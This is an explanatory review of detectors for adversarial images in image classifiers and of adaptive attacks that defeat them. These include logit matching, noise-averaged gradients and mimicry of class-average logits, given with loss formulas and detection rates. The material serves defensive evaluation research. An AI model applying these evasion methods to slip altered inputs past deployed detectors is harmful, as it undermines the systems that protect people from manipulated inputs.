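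The noise came from uniform, Gaussian and Bernoulli distributions at several strengths. For each combination of distribution and strength, the classifier had to process 256 noisy copies of the input. A majority vote among the combinations then decided whether to flag the input. Using only the best combination, with fewer copies, worked nearly as well.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has altered a picture of a dog so that the classifier labels it a cat. The log-odds of dog against cat is −3, so the classifier assigns cat about 20 times the probability of dog. With noise added, the log-odds averages −0.5, which still favors cat, but only by a factor of about 1.6. The noise has shifted the log-odds by −0.5 − (−3) = 2.5 on average.

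For ordinary pictures of cats, noise shifts this log-odds by 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The score is therefore (2.5 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 3.5. This is above the threshold of 2.5 for this pair, so the test flags the picture.

The scores can also be used to guess the picture's true class. Suppose that truck has a score of 0.4 and a threshold of 2.3. Dog exceeds its threshold by 1.0 and truck falls short of its own by 1.9, so the best guess is dog. Roth and colleagues also correct labels with a second, more complex method. For each predicted class, they trained a small logistic regression that takes all the scores as input and outputs a corrected label. They trained it on PGD images, so this part of the defence does learn from an attack.

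### Why noise undoes part of an attack

Roth and colleagues conjecture that common attacks overfit to the image they start from, producing a change that works at one point but is less effective nearby. A gradient attack repeatedly moves the image in the direction that most increases the wrong class's lead, so it ends at a point where that lead is unusually large. Adding noise samples the surrounding points, where the lead is mostly smaller. An ordinary image has not been optimized in this way, so noise reduces its predicted class's lead less.

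The effect depends on the classifier being nonlinear. If the logits were a linear function of the pixels, noise with a mean of zero would leave the average log-odds of every input unchanged. For a smooth function and weak noise with variance v in each pixel value,

average shift ≈ (v / 2) · Σⱼ ∂²fᵢ / ∂xⱼ²

The test therefore roughly measures the curvature of the log-odds around the input. An attack that moves the input to a narrow peak in the wrong class's lead puts it where this curvature is strong.

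This explains why the lead shrinks, but not why the true class benefits more than the others. One reason is that the altered image stays close to its original. With PGD at the usual budget of 8/255, it was about 13 times closer to its original than to any other image in the CIFAR-10 training or test set, so a random step away from it is more likely to bring back traces of the original class than of an unrelated one.

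The way the classifier computes its logits gives another reason. Its last layer multiplies a list of features φ(x), computed by the earlier layers, by a list of weights wᵢ for each class, so that zᵢ(x) = wᵢ · φ(x). The shift can then be written as

gᵢ(x, η) = (wᵢ − w_y) · ( φ(x + η) − φ(x) )

The most efficient way to make the wrong class y overtake the true class c is to move the features along w_y − w_c, because movement at right angles to this direction does not change the log-odds between the two classes. A gradient attack approximately follows this direction, because when the classifier is confident of the true class, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to the features is almost exactly w_c − w_y, and the attack moves against it. The attack thus leaves a large displacement in a known direction, and noise that reverses part of it raises the score for the true class.

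Measurements on CIFAR-10 were consistent with this account. PGD moved the features much further than random noise of the same size did, both overall and along the line between the two classes' weights. Adding noise to the attacked image moved the features further along that line than adding noise to an ordinary image did.

Roth and colleagues found that PGD adversarial images were slightly further from the nearest class boundary than ordinary images, with an average L2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. This ruled out the simpler explanation that these adversarial images are sensitive to noise because they lie close to a boundary, where any disturbance can change the predicted class.

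They also found that noise alone would not have corrected the labels. As they increased the noise, the true class's probability rose faster than that of the other classes, but it never became the highest. The test works because it measures changes in the log-odds, which can occur even when the label stays the same.

### Detection rates and corrected labels

The main experiments used 20 steps of PGD, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. The attacker had full access to the classifier but did not know about the test. The 7-layer and 4-layer networks in the table are plain convolutional networks, and the wide ResNet is a residual network with more channels per layer than usual.

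| Classifier | Images | Accuracy under attack, no defence | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| 7-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 3.9% | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| 4-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 14.5% | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| Inception V3 | ImageNet | 7.2% | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 7.2% | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 6.5% | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| VGG11 | ImageNet | 5.7% | 0.5% | 99.9% |
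| VGG16 | ImageNet | 6.1% | 0.3% | 99.9% |

These results are far better than those of the 2017 second networks on CIFAR-10, although the attacks differ. Running PGD for anywhere from 10 to 1,000 steps made almost no difference, which shows that the attack had converged on its objective, but that objective did not include evading the test.

With logistic regressions correcting its labels, the wide ResNet labelled 92.7% of PGD images correctly, up from 2.6%. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.2 points, to 96.0%. The 7-layer network reached 89.5% on PGD images and the 4-layer network 67.6%, both within five points of their accuracy on ordinary images.

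Roth and colleagues compared these figures with those for adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier on adversarial images with their correct labels. An adversarially trained wide ResNet scored 87.3% on ordinary images and 55.2% on PGD images. Both scores are well below those for the log-odds test, but the comparison favours the test because the attacker behind its 92.7% figure didn't know the test was there. An attack on an adversarially trained classifier targets the whole defence.

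The test also worked fairly well against attacks that were not used to train the logistic regressions. On the 7-layer network, it caught 96.1% of images from an L2 version of PGD, with an FPR of 1.0%. It caught 91.6% of C&W images, but with an FPR of 4.8%, and only 77.9% of them ended up with the right label. The weaker result on C&W, which stops at the smallest successful change, was an early sign that the score depends on an attack's stopping rule.

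### The designers' own informed attack

An attacker who knows about the noise can look for a change to the image that survives it. Roth and colleagues modelled such an attacker by averaging PGD's loss over 100 noisy copies of the image at each step, using the same kinds of noise as the test. They took the idea from Carlini and Wagner's successful attack on the dropout detector. They also tried computing gradients through the test but found averaging more effective. For this experiment, they let the FPR rise to as much as 5%.

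| Classifier (CIFAR-10) | FPR | TPR | Attacked images labelled correctly after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 4.5% | 71.4% | 56.0% |
| 7-layer network | 2.8% | 75.5% | 56.6% |
| 4-layer network | 4.1% | 81.3% | 56.5% |

The order of the classifiers has reversed. The wide ResNet had the highest TPR against the unaware attacker and has the lowest here, despite a much higher FPR than before. Its corrected accuracy of 56.0% is also almost the same as the 55.2% of the adversarially trained version, so most of the apparent advantage over adversarial training has gone. (It does keep a higher accuracy on ordinary images, 91.7% against 87.3%.)

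Roth and colleagues nevertheless wrote that an attacker aware of the defence could not evade the detector. That claim is hard to reconcile with their own figures, since the test missed more than a quarter of the attacks even on the classifier where it did best. They also compared its TPR of 71.4% with the dropout detector's 2% against Carlini and Wagner. But the dropout detector had also looked fairly strong until Carlini and Wagner found a suitable loss, so a TPR of 71.4% could mean either that the test was strong or that the attack was using the wrong loss.

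### Splitting the score into noise sensitivity and confidence

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, showed that the loss was the problem. They defeated all thirteen defences they examined, which came from leading machine-learning conferences, although the designers of nearly all of them had included an adaptive attack. They chose the log-odds test as a simple example of what they consider a common mistake, assuming that all adversarial images share the peculiarities of those from standard attacks.

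Their analysis begins by rearranging the average shift. Write E for the average over noise:

average shift = E[ zᵢ(x + η) − z_y(x + η) ] + ( z_y(x) − zᵢ(x) ) = s₁ + s₂

The term s₁ is the log-odds of class i against the predicted class when noise is present. It is high if noise often makes the classifier switch to class i. The term s₂ is the predicted class's lead over class i without noise, which measures the classifier's confidence. An attacker has to keep s₁ + s₂ low for every class i.

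In the dog example, s₁ is −0.5 and s₂ is 3. A typical real cat picture with the same confidence has an s₁ of −2.6, which gives the normal shift of 0.4. The attacked picture has ordinary confidence but is far too sensitive to noise.

Standard attacks leave one of the two terms abnormal. PGD keeps increasing the wrong class's lead while it runs, so s₂ becomes very high. The C&W attack stops just past the boundary, which keeps s₂ small. But noise easily changes the class of an image that close to the boundary, so s₁ is high. The table continues the invented example with the same mean, standard deviation and threshold.

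| Picture labelled "cat" | s₁ | s₂ | Shift | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real cat | −2.6 | 3 | 0.4 | 0 | no |
| Altered dog from the example | −0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | yes |
| PGD | −9 | 12 | 3 | 4.3 | yes |
| C&W at κ = 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.8 | yes |
| PGD averaged over noise | −10 | 12 | 2 | 2.7 | yes |

The last row corresponds to the designers' informed attack. Averaging the loss over noise makes the wrong label more stable and so lowers s₁. But PGD can still raise s₂, because ever greater confidence still improves the loss. This explains why the attack evaded the test only some of the time.

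Tramèr and colleagues add that confidence and resistance to noise could not diverge like this in logistic regression, where the logits are linear in the input and an input's distance from the boundary determines both. A deep network can be very confident about an image even when its classification has little resistance to noise. The log-odds test detects that mismatch, but an attacker can avoid creating it.

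### Matching the logits of a real image

An image will pass the test if the classifier is no more confident of its label, and no more sensitive to noise, than it is for an ordinary image. Tramèr and colleagues achieved this by giving the attack a model to copy. They picked a real image x_t from a wrong class t, recorded its logits, and used PGD to minimise

‖ z(x′) − z(x_t) ‖²

where x′ is the altered image. The altered image stays within the budget, but the classifier gives it nearly the same logits as a real image of another class.

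Suppose that a real cat picture has logits of 9 for cat, 6 for dog and 1 for truck. Ordinary PGD might bring the altered dog picture to 16, 4 and 2, and the 16 would count as a success under its loss. Under the new loss that picture is a poor result, because the squared differences from the real cat picture's logits add up to 7² + 2² + 1² = 54. The attack has to bring the cat logit down to 9 and the dog logit up to 6. The confidence term s₂ then takes an ordinary value for every class, so the attacker doesn't need to know which class's threshold the picture would have crossed.

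The experiments used the designers' code and a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the setting in which the test had caught 71.4% of attacks. The logit-matching attack always fooled the classifier, and the test caught only 17% of the images. With ten sources of noise instead of one, the test caught 10%. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this drop to the thresholds, since a defender who combines ten sources has to relax the threshold for each to keep the overall false positive rate fixed.

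In the continuing example, a matched picture might have a log-odds of −3 without noise and −2.5 with it. The shift is 0.5, so the score is (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.6, or about 0.2, and the picture easily passes the test.

The detection rate was low even though this loss does not include noise, probably because the attack stops refining the image once the logits match. The image is then less likely to end up on a narrow peak, where noise could easily undo the attack. The images that the test still caught were presumably those that happened to be sensitive to noise anyway.

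To deal with these, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the matching loss over noise. The general technique, called expectation over transformation, replaces the gradient of a randomised function with the mean of its gradients over n random draws:

∇ₓ E[ L(x + η) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σₖ ∇ₓ L(x + ηₖ)

The attack then searches for an image whose logits match those of the real one both with and without noise. If it succeeds, s₁ is close to zᵢ(x_t) − z_y(x_t) and s₂ is close to the same quantity with the opposite sign, so they cancel and the shift is near zero, below the average of 0.4 for ordinary images in the example. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the test caught 0% of the attack images, a lower rate than it flagged among ordinary ones.

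The test's designers had also tried an attack that averaged over noise, but its loss rewarded unlimited confidence, and the test still detected 71.4% of the adversarial inputs. Detection fell to zero when the averaged loss instead targeted ordinary logits. Hosseini and colleagues independently published a very similar attack on the test in 2019.

### Attackers who cannot see the classifier's parameters

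The matching attack needs gradients, so the attacker must have access to the classifier or something close to it. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine defences, including the log-odds test, against attackers without that access. The attacker trained a substitute classifier on between 1% and 100% of the original training images, labelled by querying the defended system, and then attacked the substitute.

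Their most effective attack was the momentum iterative method (MIM), which is similar to PGD but carries part of each step's direction over to the next. The table shows the share of MIM images that failed because the classifier labelled them correctly or the test flagged them. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes.

| Training data available to the attacker | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, with the test | Fashion-MNIST, no defence | Fashion-MNIST, with the test |
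|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 89.7% | 47.5% | 54.0% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 75.8% | 13.5% | 16.0% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 61.1% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 58.8% | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 57.8% | 11.1% | 13.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the test was one of two defences, out of nine, that stopped at least 25 percentage points more attacks than an undefended classifier did. Mahmood and colleagues think part of the benefit comes from leaving the attacker with less data. The system gives no class label for a query it flags, so their attacker discards that image when training the substitute. Even so, an attacker with all the training data got 42% of the images past both the classifier and the test. On Fashion-MNIST, the test made almost no difference.

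The protection also reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 21 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on Fashion-MNIST. By contrast, the original experiments had reported losses of well under one point on the two better CIFAR-10 classifiers.

The same study includes a simpler attack, MIM, in which the attacker never queries the system. The attacked images do not depend on the defence, so they allow a rough estimate of the test's error rates. On CIFAR-10, 61.6% of the MIM images fooled the undefended classifier, and the test stopped 23.3 of those 61.6 percentage points, a TPR of about 38%. If the lost accuracy on ordinary images came from false alarms, the FPR was about 23%. On Fashion-MNIST, the same calculation gives a TPR of about 2% and an FPR of about 19%, so the test flagged ordinary images far more often than successful attacks.

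Some of this loss of accuracy on ordinary images is probably due to calibration. Mahmood and colleagues re-implemented the test with a different classifier and set its CIFAR-10 thresholds using PGD images with a budget of only 0.005, or about 1.3/255. Roth and colleagues had used 8/255 and had noted that weaker attacks are harder to detect. A threshold low enough to catch very weak attacks will also catch many ordinary images. At the strictest setting, only 0.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images passed the test and were classified correctly.

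Apart from the thresholds, the transferred images may also have been harder to detect because the log-odds test detects changes that are overfitted to one network, and changes that transfer are likely to be among the least overfitted. A change that works on a classifier the attacker has never seen cannot depend too closely on the details of any one network.

Mahmood and colleagues did not try attacks that rely on queries alone and train no substitute model, because other researchers had found that even a little randomness in a system can hinder such attacks. Their results therefore do not show how well the test's noise would resist an attacker who repeats queries many times and averages the answers.

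### Combining the test with adversarial training

Matching logits should be much harder on an adversarially trained classifier. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work showing that small changes to an image can seldom give it the logits of an image from another class on such a classifier. They expect that their attack would probably fail there. They leave it to the reader to measure how well the test works with adversarial training and to design a better attack on the combination, perhaps by putting s₂ directly into the loss.

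None of the three studies ran this experiment. Roth and colleagues used adversarially trained classifiers only for comparison with their test. Mahmood and colleagues excluded adversarial training to measure what each defence contributed by itself.

There are reasons to expect some benefit. The adversarially trained wide ResNet already labels 55.2% of PGD images correctly, so the test would only have to catch the rest. An attacker who can change the logits only slightly might also struggle to pass the test and fool the classifier within the same perturbation budget.

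But the attacker only has to keep s₁ + s₂ below the threshold for each class, not reproduce a particular image's logits. Many combinations of logits do this, and the attacker can choose whichever wrong class is easiest. The test might also have less to detect, because adversarial training penalises the sharp local peaks that ordinary attacks exploit. The logits of a successful attack on such a classifier may therefore shift little under noise, much like those of a real image. The defender would also start with 87.3% accuracy on ordinary images instead of 96.2%, before counting any false alarms.

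### The maximum and variance of the logits

Later detectors have used either the logits or the noise, but not both. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds noise but examines the features one layer before the logits, and it tests batches instead of single inputs. Under an adaptive attack, it flagged 82% of adversarial batches of ten at a false alarm level of 5%.

*HOLMES* (Wen, 2024; completed in 2020) uses only the logits and adds no noise. Wen noticed that the logits of adversarial images had a lower maximum and a lower variance than those of ordinary images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the highest logit was below 10 for most adversarial images and ranged from 10 to 70 for ordinary ones.

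These adversarial images came from FGSM and from the C&W attack at its default setting of κ = 0, where the attack stops as soon as the target's logit exceeds the true class's. Neither logit therefore ends up very high, which is the small s₂ that Tramèr and colleagues describe. PGD instead produces high maximum logits, so a rule that flagged low maximum logits would miss its more confident images.

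Wen used a majority vote among small three-layer networks that take the logits as input, rather than such a rule. The detector is therefore a second network, although it detects a property of the logits that a threshold could also measure. After training on C&W and FGSM images, it caught at least 99% of the images from each attack tested on CIFAR-10, including some attacks it had not been trained on. It also flagged 9.2% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 7.4% of ImageNet images and 1.6% of MNIST digits.

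The simplest adaptive attack was to raise κ, which requires no knowledge of the detector's parameters. At κ = 12, the majority vote caught only 36% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and 43% on MNIST. Wen then retrained the small networks on images made at κ = 12, and detection returned to 99.6% and 99.4%, with slightly more false alarms. The retrained detector also caught images made at lower values of κ, but an attacker can still choose a value or a method that the new training set does not cover.

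Wen also attacked the small networks directly by adding their outputs to the C&W loss. On CIFAR-10, this fooled both the classifier and one detector 58% of the time, but the majority vote still caught 88% of those images. Attempts to fool more than one detector at once did not converge, so Wen concluded that the system was robust.

The evidence for that is weak. The attack fooled the classifier on only 65% of CIFAR-10 images, whereas the unmodified C&W attack succeeds almost every time, so the added terms evidently interfered with it. Its loss also kept rewarding a lower detector output after the detector had already accepted the image, a fault that Bryniarski and colleagues later identified in other failed attacks. Neither of Wen's attacks tried to copy a real image's logits, and an image that matched them exactly would have the same maximum logit and logit variance as the real one.

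## A second network that reads only the logits

Wen's detector learned from the logits without adding noise, and the log-odds test added noise and applied a fixed rule. Hosseini and colleagues combined learning with added noise. They gave a small network the same information that the log-odds test uses and ran both detectors against the same attacks, so differences in inputs do not affect the comparison. The network did better against every attack that was not designed to evade it. An attack that imitated ordinary logits defeated both detectors, and retraining the network helped only briefly.

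### Twenty numbers and two ways to judge them

The classifier was a ResNet-56, a 56-layer residual network, trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker had an L∞ budget of 8/255. For each image, the detector received the ten logits computed without noise and their averages over 256 noisy copies. It passed these twenty numbers through two hidden layers of 100 units each. The detector has only about 12,000 weights, and Hosseini and colleagues used just 1,000 images for it.

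The log-odds test reduces the same twenty numbers to nine shifts by subtracting the log-odds without noise from the average log-odds with noise. A network can compute the same sums in its first layer, so in principle it can learn to do anything the test does. It can also use the size of the log-odds, which the subtraction discards. Suppose one image has a lead of 3 for its predicted class without noise and 2.6 with it, and another has leads of 50 and 49.6. Both leads shift by 0.4, so the test scores the two images alike if they involve the same pair of classes, but a network can learn that a lead of 50 is abnormal.

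This matters because Hosseini and colleagues ran C&W with a target lead of 50. The table gives each detector's TPR at an FPR of 1%.

| Attack | Noise strength | Log-odds test | Network on logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.1 | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| C&W | 0.01 | 38.2% | 97.8% |
| Attack averaged over noise | 0.1 | 3.6% | 74.9% |

Both detectors work well against C&W at the higher noise strength. At the lower strength, the test misses more than 60% of attacks, while the network misses about 2%.

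The test probably performs poorly because weak noise makes its statistic hard to measure. When noise is weak, the average shift is proportional to the noise's variance, so noise a tenth as strong produces a shift a hundredth as large. The random error in an average over 256 copies shrinks only tenfold. The shift is then ten times smaller relative to the error, and the defender would need about 25,600 copies to compensate. The ten logits computed without noise have no such error, so they remain a reliable input for the network.

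The attack in the last row keeps the wrong label stable under noise, which removes most of what the test measures. With a TPR of 3.6% at an FPR of 1%, the test is close to useless against this attack. Roth and colleagues reported a TPR of 71.4% against their own noise-averaged attack, but with a different classifier, several kinds of noise and an FPR of 4.5%. The network still detected 74.9% of the attacked images, which suggests that their logits were unusual even though noise no longer changed them much.

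### Other networks trained on logits

Two other groups published networks that read logits shortly before Hosseini and colleagues, and both used the logits without noise. Their results help show when a learned detector improves on a fixed rule.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (Aigrain and Detyniecki, 2019) trains a network with three layers of 128 units to predict whether the classifier's label is correct, and compares it with a threshold on the maximum softmax probability. The table shows how many misclassified adversarial images each method caught on CIFAR-10 when set to reject 5% of correctly classified images. BIM is the iterative version of FGSM.

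| Attack | Maximum probability | Network on logits |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.1% | 92.7% |
| FGSM | 28.5% | 44.3% |
| DeepFool | 49.2% | 28.4% |

BIM makes the classifier very confident, so a rule that flags low confidence catches almost nothing. DeepFool stops just past the class boundary, where confidence is low, and the simple rule beat the network on this attack. The network had more information than the rule and could have learned it, because the maximum probability is a function of the logits. But its training set contained only 700 images from each attack, along with noise, unfamiliar images and ordinary errors, and training evidently produced a compromise that worked badly on some of them.

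In *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (2019), Li, Xie and colleagues trained a network with 10,000 hidden units to recover an attacked image's original label from the 1,000 logits of an ImageNet classifier. PGD had reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 to nearly zero, and the network's recovery rate was 75.4%. Without the hidden layer, the rate fell to 41.9%. This means that much of the useful information was in combinations of logits that no single weighted sum captures. They also found that an attack tends to leave traces in the logits of the same few classes, whichever wrong label it produces.

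Aigrain and Detyniecki found that FGSM, BIM and DeepFool all lowered the average logit on MNIST, but Li and colleagues found that PGD usually raised it on ImageNet. A threshold test designed for one case would flag the wrong inputs in the other, whereas a network can learn either pattern from examples. However, the network then depends on the attacks used to produce those examples. Aigrain and Detyniecki list the need for adversarial training data among their method's main drawbacks, and they did not test the method against an attacker who knew about the detector.

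### Imitating the average logits of a class

The mimicry attack of Hosseini and colleagues makes an altered image look ordinary to any detector that reads these twenty numbers. The attacker first computes a logit profile for each class t by averaging the logits of ordinary images of that class, once without noise (Pₜ) and once with noise (P̄ₜ).

The attacker then picks a wrong class t and changes the image so that its logits approach both parts of that class's profile. Write z for an image's logits without noise, z̄ for their average with noise, and D for the distance between two lists of logits. The loss has the form

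L(x′) = D( z(x′), Pₜ ) + D( z̄(x′), P̄ₜ )

This attack copies the average logits of a class, whereas the logit-matching attack of Tramèr and colleagues copies the logits of one real image. Like that attack, it gives the wrong label ordinary confidence and an ordinary response to noise. The attacker needs access to the classifier and some ordinary images, but not to the detector.

Even at a false positive rate of 5%, neither detector caught more than 2.2% of the mimicry examples, and the network no longer had any advantage over the test.

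A TPR below the FPR means that the detectors flagged a smaller share of attacked images than of real ones. This may be because the attack targets the average logits of real images. Suppose that the cat logit of real cat pictures ranges from 7 to 15 and averages 11. A detector is most likely to flag real pictures by mistake when they lie at the edges of that range. The attack aims every altered picture at 11, where a detector is least likely to flag it.

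That would also leave a new trace, because a large group of images with almost identical logits is unusual in itself. A detector could learn to flag images whose logits are too close to the average.

### Twenty-five rounds of retraining

Hosseini and colleagues next trained the detector on mimicry examples. It then caught 62.7% of them, so the attack had left something to detect. They then attacked the retrained detector with an adaptive attack that includes the detector's output in its loss. The detector caught only 1.7% of the resulting images.

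A defender could respond by training on the adaptive examples too, and the attacker could then attack the new detector. Hosseini and colleagues repeated this exchange for 25 rounds. In each round, they trained the network for five epochs, or passes through the data, on 1,000 adaptive examples and 1,000 ordinary ones.

After the last round of retraining, the network caught 83.1% of mimicry examples at an FPR of 5%, but it caught only 2.9% against a new adaptive attack. Retraining had improved its detection of the earlier attack but had hardly changed its performance against an attacker who targeted its current version.

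The retrained detector of Metzen and colleagues did better, with an accuracy above 70% against an attack designed to fool both it and the classifier. But their attacker could change each pixel by only one level out of 255, compared with eight here, and their detector read the activity of an inner layer, which carries far more information than the logits.

### Whether logits can support a robust detector

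From these results, Hosseini and colleagues concluded that logit statistics cannot be the basis of a robust detector. A simple argument also supports this conclusion. If an attacker can alter a picture of a dog until its twenty numbers equal those of a real cat picture, any detector that reads only those numbers must treat the two pictures alike, so it can't reject the altered dog without also rejecting the real cat. More generally, if the numbers for attacked images have the same distribution as those for ordinary images, the TPR equals the FPR at every threshold, no matter how large the detector is or how long it is trained.

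The conclusion therefore depends on the classifier, which determines what logits an attacker can produce within the budget. On an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, the attacker can adjust 3,072 pixel values and needs to control only twenty numbers. With that freedom, the mimicry attack gets nearly every image past two detectors. Tramèr and colleagues also reduced the detection rate to zero on a wide ResNet, so the result is probably not specific to ResNet-56.

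The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector is trained on the differences between the outputs of a classifier and a second version that first applies a wavelet transform, which splits the image into coarse and fine detail. It relies on the theory that the two outputs will differ for adversarial images. Its designers reported that attacks with a budget of 0.01 succeeded at most 9% of the time. Bryniarski and colleagues raised this to 93% at a false positive rate of 5%, and to 100% at a budget of 8/255.

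In the other case, Tramèr and colleagues examined a classifier that uses class profiles as a defence. It rejects an input if its class probabilities differ too much from the training average for the predicted class. They altered CIFAR-10 images so that each one's internal features matched those of a real image from another class, and the attack succeeded every time. The class probabilities depend only on those features, so they also became typical of the other class.

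The 25-round experiment is weaker evidence for the general claim than the mimicry attack. A detector can fail because the logits lack the information it needs or because it was poorly trained, and this detector's training was modest. If every round used new images, it saw 25,000 adaptive examples. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, trained their CIFAR-10 classifiers for 110 epochs and attacked the training images anew in each epoch, for a total of about 5.5 million attacked images. A network with twenty inputs needs far fewer examples than a classifier, but the experiment can't show that 25 rounds were enough. It also kept the classifier fixed, so it didn't test whether retraining the classifier could make ordinary logits harder to imitate.

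### Changing the classifier instead

Hosseini and colleagues tested only an undefended classifier, so their results don't show whether mimicry would work on an adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues expected logit matching to fail on such a classifier.

Pang and colleagues measured how much a logit test gains from adversarial training. They rejected images with a low maximum probability, setting the threshold to reject at most 5% of correctly classified images. On a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy on PGD images was 0.22% without rejection and 0.18% with it. On an adversarially trained classifier, rejection raised accuracy from 53.6% to 57.2%. Nearly all of the protection came from the classifier itself, and the attack was not designed to avoid rejection.

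Pang and colleagues also searched for the smallest change that would fool both an adversarially trained classifier and a detector based on the energy, which is computed from the logits alone. Fooling the classifier took an average L2 distance of 0.85, and fooling both took 2.42. That is an increase of about 185%, compared with 34% for the network on inner layers in 2017. But they counted an attack as successful only if the detector gave the altered image a higher confidence score than half of the training images. A detector in real use has to accept most ordinary images, so its threshold would be easier to pass and the increase would be smaller.

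A developer can also train the classifier so that its logits reveal attacks. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) describes training the classifier to give low confidence on adversarial images, so that a simple threshold on the maximum probability can reject them. The method performed well in tests with attacks that directly maximised confidence, including kinds of attack that the training had not used. This is the most direct counterexample to the claim that logits cannot support a detector.

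The system did not hold up well under a stronger attack. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) reports how often such a system either labelled an altered CIFAR-10 image correctly or rejected it. Under the original attack, it did so for 43.7% of images with the type of attack used in training and 38.2% with other types. A stronger attack reduced these figures to 27.7% and 8.8%. Adversarial training can provide more protection on its own. A classifier that Pang and colleagues trained this way labelled 48.6% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, without rejecting any.

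### More classes, more scores or the whole image

A classifier with more classes than CIFAR-10's ten gives the attacker more logits to imitate, but larger images also give the attacker more values to adjust. An ImageNet classifier would supply the detector with 2,000 numbers instead of 20, and a photograph 299 pixels square has about 134 adjustable values for each of those numbers, compared with 154 on CIFAR-10. This comparison ignores the limit on how far each value may move, so it can't settle whether mimicry would work, though it gives no reason to expect that more classes alone would stop it. Li and colleagues' ImageNet results show that PGD leaves traces in 1,000 logits, but they don't show that an attacker would be unable to remove them.

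A defender can also read scores that the classifier does not need for its decision. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The model classifies an image by comparing it with the class names, while a small detector network reads its scores for a separate set of general descriptions. An attacker who only wants to change the label has no reason to keep these scores normal, but an informed attacker can include them in the loss, as Hosseini and colleagues did with the noisy logits.

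Other detectors look at the image itself. The verifier in *Learning to Verify*, by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, caught 38.8% of CIFAR-10 images from an attack aimed at it, at a budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%. The retrained logit network caught 2.9% at the same budget and false positive rate. The verifier is also a far larger network and had more training, so the gap cannot be attributed to its inputs alone.

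## Second networks trained against attackers who know them

The network that read twenty logit values was still easy to fool after 25 rounds of retraining. A network that reads the whole image has far more information to learn from. Several groups, starting with Metzen and colleagues in 2017, have trained such networks on attacks aimed at the detector. These detectors resist informed attackers much better than any logit test on an ordinary classifier. But in the most detailed recent experiment, more than half of the attacks still succeeded, and the protection came mainly from the training rather than from having a second network.

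### One detector for each class

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, trained a separate detector for each of the ten classes in MNIST and in CIFAR-10. For example, they trained the CIFAR-10 cat detector to give real pictures of cats a high score and everything else a low score, even when an attacker has altered a picture to raise its score.

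Write hₖ(x) for the probability that detector k assigns to x being a real member of class k. Its training minimises

E[ −log hₖ(x) ] + E[ max −log( 1 − hₖ(x′ + δ) ) ]

where x is an unaltered picture of class k, x′ is a picture of any other class, and the maximum runs over all changes δ within the budget. PGD approximates that maximum. The training is asymmetrical because the attack alters only the pictures from other classes.

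The formula does not include the classifier. An earlier version of the objective counted only changes that also made the classifier output k. Without that condition, the attacker has more changes to choose from, so the new loss is never lower than the old one. A detector that keeps the new loss low therefore also resists attackers who must fool the classifier at the same time.

Yin and colleagues used the detectors in two ways. In the integrated version, an ordinary classifier labels the image, and the detector for that label accepts or rejects it. The generative version uses only the detectors. It chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low.

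The single detectors resisted attack well. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, their AUCs under attack ranged from 0.79 for cats to 0.96 for cars. Increasing the attack from 40 steps to 500 lowered the aeroplane detector's AUC only from 0.923 to 0.920. A dog detector for larger ImageNet photographs had an AUC of 0.97 with a budget of 0.02. When Yin and colleagues allowed larger changes, the attacked pictures showed visible features of the target class, which suggests that the detectors had learned what the classes look like.

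This depended on the attack used in training. With a smaller budget of 2/255, Yin and colleagues trained one detector on PGD with steps of 0.5/255 and another on PGD with steps of 1/255. Under a ten-step attack, the detector trained on larger steps had the higher AUC, 0.997 against 0.987. Under an attack with 40 much finer steps, its AUC fell to 0.885, while the other detector's was 0.989. The larger training steps had produced noisy images that were easy to tell from photographs, so the detector learned little about subtler changes.

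### Targeting one class at a time

To attack the integrated version, Yin and colleagues first tried Carlini and Wagner's method of merging the classifier and the detectors into one function. The search tended to get stuck, with the classifier's label switching back and forth while the detectors kept rejecting the image. They replaced this method with a two-stage loss. While the classifier's label is right, the attack targets the classifier. When the label is wrong, it raises the highest score among the detectors for the nine wrong classes.

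Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defence to withstand their own attacks, because its designers "seemed to have done everything right". But they noticed a flaw in the second stage. The system uses only the detector for the class that the classifier outputs. Suppose the classifier labels an altered picture of a dog as a cat, while the horse detector has the highest score of the nine. The attack then keeps raising the horse score, which uses up part of a limited perturbation budget without affecting whether the cat detector accepts the picture.

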